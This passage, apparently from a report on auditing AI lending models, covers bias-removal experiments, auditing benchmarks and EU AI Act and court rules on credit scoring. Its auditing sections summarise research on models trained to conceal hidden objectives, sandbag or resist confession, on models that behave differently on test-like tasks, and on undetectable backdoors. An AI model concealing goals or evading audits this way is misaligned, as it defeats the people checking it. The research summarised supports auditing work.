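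The model could make equal decisions and still use race, because race could have opposite effects inside it that cancel out. To detect that, a researcher would have to remove one of the effects and see whether the decisions became unequal.

### Tests that swap or remove the information

Swapping information between real applicants avoids oversized pushes. Nguyen and Tan searched for the set of directions that carried race in a model's activations. They then replaced that part of one applicant's activations with the same part from another's, so the inserted values were ones the model had produced in normal processing. In 74–85% of cases, the resulting decision matched the one the model made when the researchers changed the name in the application instead.

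Their models had a visible bias, so they could also test whether removing the information reduced the bias. In university admissions decisions, replacing each applicant's racial component with the average across applicants cut a small Gemma model's bias by 37–57%. But the method didn't always work when the task was reworded, and the directions that represent race in one prompt may not represent it in another.

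Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran a removal test on hiring using several models, including Gemma-3-12B. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed the names to signal race and sex. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the four openly available models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in their interview recommendations.

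The gaps widened, to as much as 12 points, when the researchers added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one comparison, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

The researchers then edited the activations. Let u be a vector of length 1 in the direction that separates the two racial groups, and let b be the midpoint between the groups' average positions along it. Then

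h′ = h − (h·u − b) × u,

where h·u is the position of h along that direction. For example, if one group averages 10 and the other 14, the edit places every applicant at 12. The researchers did the same for sex, at every layer and every token. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, yet the edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network.

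This is much better evidence of use than a decision that flips under a 40-fold push. The gap existed before the activations were edited, and it nearly disappeared when the edit made the applicants indistinguishable along one direction. The edit also lowered Gemma-3-12B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 73.2% to 69.5%. A cruder edit that set the position along that direction to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that this sensitivity may be related to Gemma-3's exceptionally large activations, which is another reason for caution about large pushes in the mortgage experiment.

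Their hiring gaps also went in an unexpected direction, always favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also found an advantage for Black and female candidates across 29 models and 177 occupations. In the mortgage experiment, pushing Gemma-3-12B toward the Black-name average turned approvals into denials. Lending and hiring are different tasks, but using the steering result to predict the same model's hiring bias would have given the wrong direction.

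Removal has also helped researchers study what happens to a bias after training reduces it. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) asked models to continue neutral sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and counted how often the person became a woman or a man. They scored each profession from −1 (always a man) to 1 (always a woman). Further training against gender bias moved Llama-3.1-8B's score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17.

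Inside the model, the professions moved closer together along a gender direction but remained further apart than along most of the 200 random directions tested. The model expressed the bias again when given an instruction that invited stereotypes. The trained model's internal ordering of the professions also still matched the biases it had expressed before training, which suggests that training changed what the model expressed more than the associations behind it.

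Bouchouchi and colleagues acknowledge that correlation doesn't show that a model uses the gender direction, so they removed the direction from the original model. Their measure of stereotyping across professions, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.44 to 0.08. In the trained model, given the instruction that invited stereotypes, removing the direction lowered the measure from 0.39 to 0.11.

These figures probably overstate the case, because the measure counts words such as "she" and "his". A model that can't represent gender can hardly choose between those words, whether or not it associates nursing with women. *GKnow* (2026) found that stereotypes and factual knowledge about gender are severely entangled inside language models, and concluded that removing components is an unreliable way to correct bias. Race in a mortgage application is a cleaner case, because the correct answer never depends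 on it.

The removal tests in hiring and admissions began with a visible gap in decisions between groups. The mortgage experiment had almost no gap, so removing the racial direction could not have reduced it by much. Removal is the strongest available test of whether a model uses such a direction, but it can measure little in the mortgage case, where Tripathy and Buckmann most need it.

### Whether a fault under intervention breaks a rule

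A bias that appears only when a researcher alters the activations probably doesn't breach a ban on disparate treatment. The ban concerns how a lender treats applicants, and information that a model encodes but doesn't use hasn't affected how anyone is treated. Loan officers who meet applicants in person usually know their sex and often their race, and no one calls that discrimination until it influences a decision. The 22 mismatched pairs are more serious legally, because the name changed the result without anyone altering the activations.

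Tripathy and Buckmann answer that a model which still contains the information is fair only while something suppresses the information's influence, and that new instructions, further training or an update could undo the suppression. In their tests, both prompting and light retraining made Gemma-3 favour applicants with White-associated names. But the retraining result doesn't show that the model was biased beforehand, because a model only needs to tell the names apart to learn a new rule about them.

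Research in which nobody set out to make a model biased supports the robustness argument better. In the hiring study, the details about employers were ordinary text from public careers pages. Bouchouchi and colleagues found that their training against gender bias worked on short continuations and on reading exercises for English learners, but not on bedtime stories about the same professions.

Whether a lender asks a model for an approval decision or an interest rate can also affect how the model treats different groups. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave five openly available models 197 simulated mortgage profiles and asked each model for an interest rate. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the models quoted Black applicants rates that were on average 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher than those for otherwise identical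 White applicants. Llama-3.1-8B, which approved the two groups equally in the paired audit, had the smallest gap, at 5 basis points. When the profile named a university instead of a race, its gap was 4 basis points. The studies don't contradict each other, because names, stated race and universities are different signals, but equal approvals don't guarantee equal prices.

Equal decisions can even depend on one line of the prompt. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an audit in which several companies' models recommended more denials for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap. A lender that relied on such an instruction would need a new audit if it later removed it.

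All these failures showed up in outputs, so a regulator could require lenders to test a model with the exact prompt, documents and answer format they use, and to test it again after every change. The tests should also look like ordinary work. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that models with safety training suppressed stereotypes on tasks that resembled bias tests but still produced them on other tasks. The mortgage audit, with its short list of fields and a name at the top, looks more like a bias test than a real loan file.

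Measuring a model's internals could help direct those tests. If a model strongly encodes race at the layers where steering changes decisions, an auditor has a reason to try more prompts, more kinds of documents and more borderline applicants. Fuentes and Mueller offer some support for this use of internals. In their tests, stating a user's race or sex shifted the models' internal expertise score but barely changed the reading level of their answers. Steering the expertise direction in a separate hiring task did change hiring rates. An auditor who saw only the answers would have had little reason to examine hiring.

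Treating the internal signal as a fault in itself would be harder to justify. Any language model that reads names well will probably encode something about race, so nearly all such models would break a rule against encoding it. Removing the information can also damage other abilities, as it did in Gemma-3-12B. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether removal is desirable, because the information may have legitimate uses.

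They propose instead that vendors show that steering does not systematically change decisions. This test needs a limit on steering strength. The paired decisions suggest that Gemma-3 would pass with a multiplier of 1, but it failed with 40. To set a limit between the two, a regulator would need to know how far a new prompt or model update moves the activations in practice, which the experiment did not measure.

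## What auditors find with and without access to internals

Tripathy and Buckmann knew they were looking for race. An auditor who has no specific suspicion has a harder job, because a model might misuse maternity pay, a postcode or some combination of fields that nobody has thought to vary. Access to internals ought to help most here. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether it does, usually by hiding a known fault in a model and counting how often auditors with different tools find it. Auditors who could only query the model have usually done about as well as those who could also look inside it, and sometimes better.

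### Arguments for more access and for less

Casper and colleagues expect the opposite. They argue that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter, because a model accepts far too many to try them all, and that the results depend on those guesses. Such auditors also can't tell whether an answer came from the model or from a filter around it. An auditor with the weights can calculate a gradient, which measures how much each small change to an input would change the output, and use it to search for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether suppressed behaviour comes back.

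Access to internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently. A lender could try the same test with race or sex, but it would seldom find that the activations lacked this information. Gemma-3 plainly distinguished the two groups of names, and Gillis could predict age and marital status from ordinary mortgage fields, so a conventional credit model's activations would probably reveal those traits too.

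Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for any audit. They add that the auditor needn't redesign a black-box test when the lender changes the model's architecture. Whether an auditor needs more access depends on the rule. A disparate impact rule, for example, concerns approval rates, which the auditor can measure directly by querying the model.

Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which forces a regulator to decide which side loses when the evidence is weak. Suppose a rule lets two groups' approval rates differ by up to 5 percentage points. An auditor tests 200 applicants from each group, about half of whom get loans, and finds a gap of 3 points. The standard error is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200), or 5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be between −7 and 13 points.

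Neither the auditor nor the lender can show whether the gap exceeds 5 points, so the lender passes if the law presumes compliance and fails if it presumes non-compliance. With 20,000 applicants in each group, the range narrows to between 2 and 4 points, and the lender passes either way. Only a presumption of non-compliance gives the lender a reason to offer the larger test.

### Searching for a hidden objective

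*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known blind search. The researchers trained a language model to pursue high scores in training at the expense of what the scores were meant to measure, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

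That result shows that a blind search can succeed, but it is weak evidence about the value of any particular kind of access. Four teams are too few for a fair comparison, and a team can't repeat the search once it knows the answer. The game also had no innocent models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models in a game about concealed abilities, and the auditing team classified only 1 of 5 models correctly, and 2 of 5 once it could retrain them.

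An audit can be repeated many times if a language-model agent replaces the people. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave an agent tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability and set it the same hidden-objective task. It succeeded in 13% of attempts. Single runs tended to stick with an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Human auditors may have the same weakness, in which case several small teams working separately would be a better use of a supervisor's money than one large team.

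Sheshadri and colleagues used a similar agent to compare tools. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained all of them not to disclose the behaviour. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied prompts for the target model to continue. The white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 points on the models with the more effective training against confession. Steering the target model toward honesty lowered success the most, to 22.3% overall, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and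 the agent investigated those instead.

Some successes don't show up in the averages. In one set of models, the agent found one of the behaviours, scepticism about laws to regulate AI, in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and regulation helped the agent decide what to ask about. The mortgage experiment seemed to support using internals in this way, to design better output tests. But with the helper-written prompts, the agent found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

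Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Of the 14 behaviours, this is one of the closest to what a fair lending auditor looks for, since it depends on who is asking. None of the white-box tools helped. The agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

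These figures depend on the agent as well as the tools. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that sometimes had the right evidence but misread it. A better agent might get more from the same activations.

Some biases are also easier to find than others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in medical language models and used an agent to look for them. The agent did best on race and worst on age. Black-box audits worked much better on models that mentioned the bias in their written answers (a correlation of 0.79), so they may work less well on a model that answers only "approve" or "deny".

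### Decisions from named fields

Most of the behaviours in *AuditBench* appear in conversation. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a credit decision. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no from ten named fields, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of those fields. Some models learned to give their true reasons, some to give false ones and some to give none. An agent saw ten randomly chosen decisions from a model, sometimes with extra evidence, and had to predict that model's other decisions.

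| Evidence besides the ten decisions | Accuracy, no reasons | Accuracy, true reasons | Accuracy, false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients (best version) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, but a program that assumes the rule is a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

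Gradients were the only evidence from inside the models that reliably helped. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores tracked which fields affected the decision, while most of the other tools mainly tracked which field the model was reading. An auditor already knows that an application mentions income and needs to learn whether income affected the decision. When models gave no reasons, gradients raised the agent's score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100, which would help a lender writing adverse action notices.

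The last row of the table is a warning against crediting too much to inside access. The program had only the ten decisions and the correct assumption that the rule was a decision tree, and it came within about 3 points of the gradients. More queries also reduced the gradients' advantage, which was about 10 points when the agent saw only three decisions and shrank as the number grew. On this kind of task, access to internals mostly saves queries, and a lender testing its own model can run thousands of them. (None of the methods did well on rules with four fields, where accuracy was 57–61%.)

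Conventional risk models, which take numbers instead of text, suit black-box auditing even better. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 named fields. They then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies: a subgroup whose risk the model underestimated, a risk factor that worked backwards, or an implausible jump in risk. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same model, whose reversed risk factor had the smallest effect of those reversed.

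Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of two clean networks hardly changed how well it could describe them: its approximations explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' scores with the weights and 94.7% without. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) had already reported much the same in simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights. Performance depended instead on whether the model could run calculations. When it couldn't, GPT-6 Astra could reliably read a network of 353 weights but not one of 3,457.

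The stroke audit also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those described something the model did, but the effect was usually too small to matter. Of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, 21 reported at least one problem. A bank would have to check every claim before acting on it, but it could do so with more queries. The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

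The auditor also had a hint, because its instructions named the three kinds of problem to report. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to search for those three kinds found all 24 flaws. Each planted subgroup covered 6–13% of patients, whereas the rule in the hypothetical model Plus didn't apply to any of 3,000 past applicants.

For a model with named fields, though, rarity is less of an obstacle than it looks, because an auditor can invent applicants. Suppose the lender's fields reduce to 40 yes-or-no conditions. The auditor starts with an applicant whom the model comfortably approves, then switches on each condition alone and each pair of conditions:

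1 + 40 + (40 × 39)/2 = 821 applications.

One of those pairs is maternity pay with a loan above 90% of the property's price, so 821 designed applications would expose the rule that 3,000 real ones did not. Some of the other refusals would be justified, and someone would have to identify which. The number of applications also grows quickly. Covering every set of three conditions takes another 9,880, and there are 658,008 sets of five.

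The case for inside access is better for a language model that reads bank statements, because it has no list of 40 conditions to combine. One promising method needs permission to retrain the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that light retraining on a small, fixed set of examples revealed hidden behaviours, even when the auditor didn't know what triggered them. Nobody has yet compared this method properly with other auditing methods.

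### Faults that nobody planted

Testing on planted faults may make tools that examine a model's internals look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that narrow training often leaves a trace in the activations, such as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. A fault that arises in ordinary training usually responds to something ordinary in the input, so nothing stands out in the activations.

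They therefore collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted in language models, mostly responses to real users' prompts, and found the causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function in a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's two parameters, the model did so in 1 of 30. An agent then had to predict whether an edit would change a behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone.

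The tools' descriptions nearly always included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Without that link, a lender told that a model represented "wages from a theatre" and "unstable income" while reading an application wouldn't know whether the first led to the second.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to inside access. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviours that a prompt edit could explain, and they barred the agent from steering the model, since that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence only against reading activations, since altering them wasn't tested. They also reviewed four published cases in which an inside tool had been used to form a hypothesis about why a model misbehaved, and judged that a language model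 could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour. But an auditor who hasn't yet noticed any misbehaviour has nothing to describe, and the sparse autoencoder that pointed toward AI regulation was helping the auditor notice it.

### What no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some hidden behaviour cannot be detected by any audit that relies on queries. Its example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. A dishonest trainer can alter any classifier so that it behaves differently on certain secret inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one with query access and realistic computing power can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ.

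For some training methods, seeing the weights and the training data doesn't help auditors either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two fairly simple kinds of model, but not for the large networks behind chatbots.

The theorem is about sabotage. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces undetectable behaviour, so it says little about a lending model that nobody has tampered with. It also leaves a saboteur unable to hide the faults that fair lending law is mainly about. For an altered model to pass as normal, the secret inputs must be vanishingly rare among real applications. A bias against women responds to ordinary features of ordinary applicants, and so does the rule in Plus, so the proof doesn't protect either from discovery. (It doesn't guarantee that anyone will discover them, of course.)

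A supervisor still can't accept clean test results as proof that a supplier is honest. One alternative is to verify how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this feasible in principle when the bank is only renting computing power, but much harder when the bank hires the supplier for its expertise, as is usually the case.

The later *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the danger is smaller when saboteurs can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. A defender who has the weights, and as many labelled examples as the saboteur used, can then reconstruct the condition that triggers the hidden behaviour. Those examples may be hard to get, but in this case access to the weights does give the defender a guarantee.

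### When a vendor holds the model

A bank that builds its own credit network can run any of these tests, but one that rents a language model can usually only send it text and read the replies. A supervisor who examines the rented model through the bank has no more access than the bank does.

Even the black-box experiments assumed access that a vendor's interface may not allow. Liu and Yang's auditor received a precise risk score for every invented patient. The best tools in *AuditBench* controlled how the model's reply began, or had it continue text outside the usual chat format. If a vendor's interface returns only decisions, a tester will notice a fault only when it changes a decision.

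A bank could reasonably ask its vendor for scores as well as decisions, permission to send thousands of test cases, and a model version that stays fixed between testing and use. None of these reveals the weights, and judging by the experiments on named fields, they would give the bank most of what inside access offers for that kind of decision.

For cases that need more, Casper and colleagues describe ways to examine a model without taking a copy. The vendor could let auditors run their own analyses on its servers, or auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and have the vendor run them on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the vendor's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants. Financial auditors already handle clients' secrets under confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's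 staff may be a bigger risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make remote access both flexible and secure.

One such inspection could serve every bank that rents the same model, which would make the cost easier to justify, but each bank would still have to test its own prompts and documents. A bank that can't get adequate access could instead download the weights of an open model and run it on its own computers, though that model might be less capable.

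Vendors have little reason to grant access to a model's internals as long as banks may use the model until someone proves it faulty. If a bank had to show that the model was sound before using it, a vendor that refused access would lose the sale.

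## European law on credit scoring systems

The EU's AI Act requires providers of credit scoring systems to show that their systems comply before anyone uses them. This burden could push providers to open their models. But the relevant duties don't apply until December 2027, and providers will be able to meet most of them with evidence about data, design and outputs.

### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

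The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which Annex III lists by use. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but it exempts fraud detection and doesn't extend to loans to companies. A recital also leaves out models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system or supplies it under its own name, and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

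A language model that only finds salary payments in a bank statement might fall outside the listing, because Article 6 exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of people from their personal data, so a model that labels an applicant's income "unstable" probably doesn't qualify. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, but must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request.

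The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the affected uses.

Systems already in use on that date remain exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender could start using a neural network in November 2027 and not have to document it under the Act for as long as the design stayed the same. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on whether retraining on newer loans counts as a significant change.

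### What the provider must document

A provider must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and the European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists its contents. The items that matter most for internals are these:

| Item | What the provider must describe | Could input-output evidence satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design, 2(b) | The system's "general logic", key design choices, what it optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters" | Partly: tests can measure how much each input matters, but design choices have to come from the developer's records |
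| Architecture, 2(c) | How the software components fit together | No, though a diagram would do |
| Training data, 2(d) | Where the data came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it | Yes, with records of the data |
| Interpretation, 2(e) | An assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | Yes, probably with a SHAP chart |
| Testing, 2(g) | Measures of accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, with signed test reports | Yes |
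| Performance and risks, 3 | Accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and sources of discrimination | Yes for accuracy; only partly for faults that no test has triggered |

The list in Annex IV does not mention activations or a trained network's weights, unless "parameters" means weights. Article 11 lets the Commission amend the annex to keep up with technical progress, so the list could change without a new law.

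For now, no outsider has to read the documentation before a credit model goes into use. Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessor, so a provider of credit scoring software certifies its own product.

### Interpretation, oversight and accuracy

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its outputs and use them properly. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing it be able to understand its limits, interpret its outputs and override it. Suppose a loan officer sees an estimated default risk of 20% and a chart that attributes most of it to missed payments. The officer can interpret the score and overrule it, which is roughly what the two articles require. But neither article sets a test for whether the chart accurately shows how the model produced the score.

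In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticize the Act for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably and for setting no measurable standard of fairness. They also warn of "fairwashing", in which explanation software makes a biased model appear unbiased. A provider could probably satisfy Articles 13 and 14 with post-hoc explanations, even if these misled the loan officer.

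Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Output tests are the natural evidence for accuracy and robustness. Cybersecurity is harder to demonstrate, because the provider must also guard against attackers who tamper with training data or with components that someone else trained. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that clean test results can't rule out tampering, so a provider that buys a trained component also needs some evidence of how the supplier made it.

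### The right to an explanation

*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, lets a refused applicant ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a loan officer made the final decision based on the system's output. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

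A bank could meet most of this requirement without examining the model's internals. It can describe the system's role from its own procedures ("we refuse anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%"), and it can find the main factors by changing details in the application and checking how the estimate changes.

The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from Austria's social affairs ministry gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act would take effect, and the July amendment left that date in place. But the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act. Read literally, it means that a lender whose system was in use before December 2027 does not have to give explanations under Article 86 until it redesigns the system.

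Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical effect may be limited because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already contains a similar right. From 20 November 2026, a 2023 directive on consumer credit also requires member states to let borrowers obtain an explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic, and a review by a person. The directive covers ordinary consumer loans but not mortgages. Article 86 may therefore matter most to mortgage applicants whose bank had an employee make the final decision, since the GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without human involvement.

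### What supervisors can demand

*Article 74*, in the European Commission's text, normally makes a bank's national financial supervisor responsible for enforcing the Act on the bank's credit systems. Where necessary, the supervisor gets full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. It can see source code only as a last resort, when it gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has exhausted tests and documents or found them insufficient.

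A neural network's source code defines its layers and how the computer runs them, but training sets the weights, so the code isn't the same as the model's internals. Plain and Plus, the two hypothetical models that differ only in a rule about maternity pay, could run on identical code.

Annex VII of the Act explicitly allows outside assessors of biometric systems to examine the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", once other means have failed. Article 74 has no such wording, but it preserves authorities' powers under general EU product law, which include demanding technical data and reverse-engineering samples. A financial supervisor could probably use those powers to obtain a model's weights, but a bank or vendor would have grounds to object.

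The July amendment gave a clearer power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". The power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except those provided by financial institutions. If a language-model developer sells a bank a finished scoring system, the AI Office supervises the developer and the financial supervisor supervises the bank. If the bank builds the system itself, only the financial supervisor oversees it, without the AI Office's explicit power.

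If a bank builds on a rented model, the Act requires the supplier to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the bank needs to comply fully. The amended law adds fines for suppliers that don't. The amount of access depends on what compliance requires. If test results and a description of the design are enough, the supplier can withhold the model's weights.

### How the Act fits with bank supervision

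The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidelines for the EU's bank supervisors, compared the Act's duties with existing banking and payments law. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*, the EBA reported in November 2025 finding no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new or revised guidelines. In 2026 and 2027, the EBA plans to promote a common approach among supervisors and cooperation with the authorities that enforce the Act.

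To account for this overlap, the Act lets banks reuse much of what they already do. A bank that follows banking rules on internal governance meets most of the duty to have a quality management system, though not the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. Banks can also keep the documentation and logs that the Act requires with the records they keep under banking law.

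Although the two sets of rules don't contradict each other, bank supervision mostly guards against losses to the bank, and the Act against harm to applicants. In its 2020 guidelines on lending, the EBA already expects banks that automate credit decisions to understand their models' methods and limitations, which resembles conceptual soundness in the American guidance. But the guidelines don't specify how deeply a bank must understand a neural network, and the EBA has decided not to revise them.

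### What the Court of Justice requires

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has ruled twice on how much the GDPR lets a person learn about an automated credit decision.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only sent scores to lenders.

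The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't refused the loan, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose language model labels an applicant's income "unstable", if the label largely determines the lender's decision.

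*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as inadequate. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, which the Court interpreted as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result.

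The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. A company can't meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people couldn't use either to contest the decision. A system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

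The scorecard from the discussion of conceptual soundness shows why that is more useful than a formula. It gave a risk of about 20% to an applicant with one missed payment and debt payments at 40% of income. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 15%. Few applicants could work out from the formula what to dispute. But if the lender explained that the risk would have been 10% without the missed payment, or just under 15% with debt payments at 33% of income, an applicant who had never missed a payment would know that the record was wrong.

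A lender can calculate these figures with black-box access, so the Court's suggestion favours input-output evidence. But lenders could abuse it in the same way as American reason codes, because they choose which change to report. If Plus refused an applicant for combining maternity pay with a large loan, the lender could truthfully say that a 90% loan would have succeeded and never mention maternity pay. That answer should fail the Court's wider test, which requires that applicants be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. However, the applicant would have no obvious reason to suspect an omission.

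The Court also limited companies' use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that claims one must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's, case by case. National law can't exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision had done. An official may therefore see a formula that the applicant never sees. If the formula is a scorecard, the official can check the company's explanation against it. A neural network's weights would be much less help, and the official would probably have to test the model's outputs instead.

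### Two readings of "general logic"

The phrase "general logic" in Annex IV could mean either a system's design choices and the main factors it uses, or the mechanism inside the trained model that produces its decisions. Providers would have to study weights and activations only under the second reading.

Most of the text supports the first reading. Annex IV places the phrase under "design specifications", next to the developer's assumptions and what the system is designed to optimise for. Legislators wrote explicit provisions, as in Annex VII, where they wanted someone to be able to examine a trained model's parameters.

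In the phrase "the relevance of the different parameters", "parameters" more naturally means the factors a system considers, such as income and missed payments. The phrase is still the best textual support for the second reading, because engineers call a network's weights parameters. But under that reading, a provider using Gemma-3-12B would have to explain the relevance of about 12 billion numbers, almost none of which means anything alone.

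A better argument for the second reading is the purpose of the documentation, which must demonstrate compliance and give authorities the information to assess it. If a provider could show compliance with some requirement only by examining the model's internals, a description of the design would not be enough. So far this argument applies only narrowly, because the requirements on accuracy, robustness and data can mostly be tested in other ways.

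The Court's rulings don't decide what Annex IV means, since they concern a different law and explanations written for applicants. For those explanations, they do rule out the loosest version of the first reading, under which a general account of the design and the usual factors would be enough, because the explanation must describe what the company "actually applied" to this person's data. The Court requires a faithful account of how the applicant's data affected the result, in terms the applicant can understand, rather than a full account of the calculation. A lender can usually check from outside the model whether such an account is faithful if the model uses named fields, but perhaps not if it is a language model that reads letters and bank statements. In that case, the Court's standard could eventually lead the lender to examine the model's internals.

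The Commission has not yet settled the question. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the Commission released draft guidelines on 19 May, after missing a February deadline. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and leave the requirements to later guidelines. The amended Act obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the duty to write the Annex IV documentation, but sets no date for them. In July, the Act's recitals still described the technical standards as delayed.

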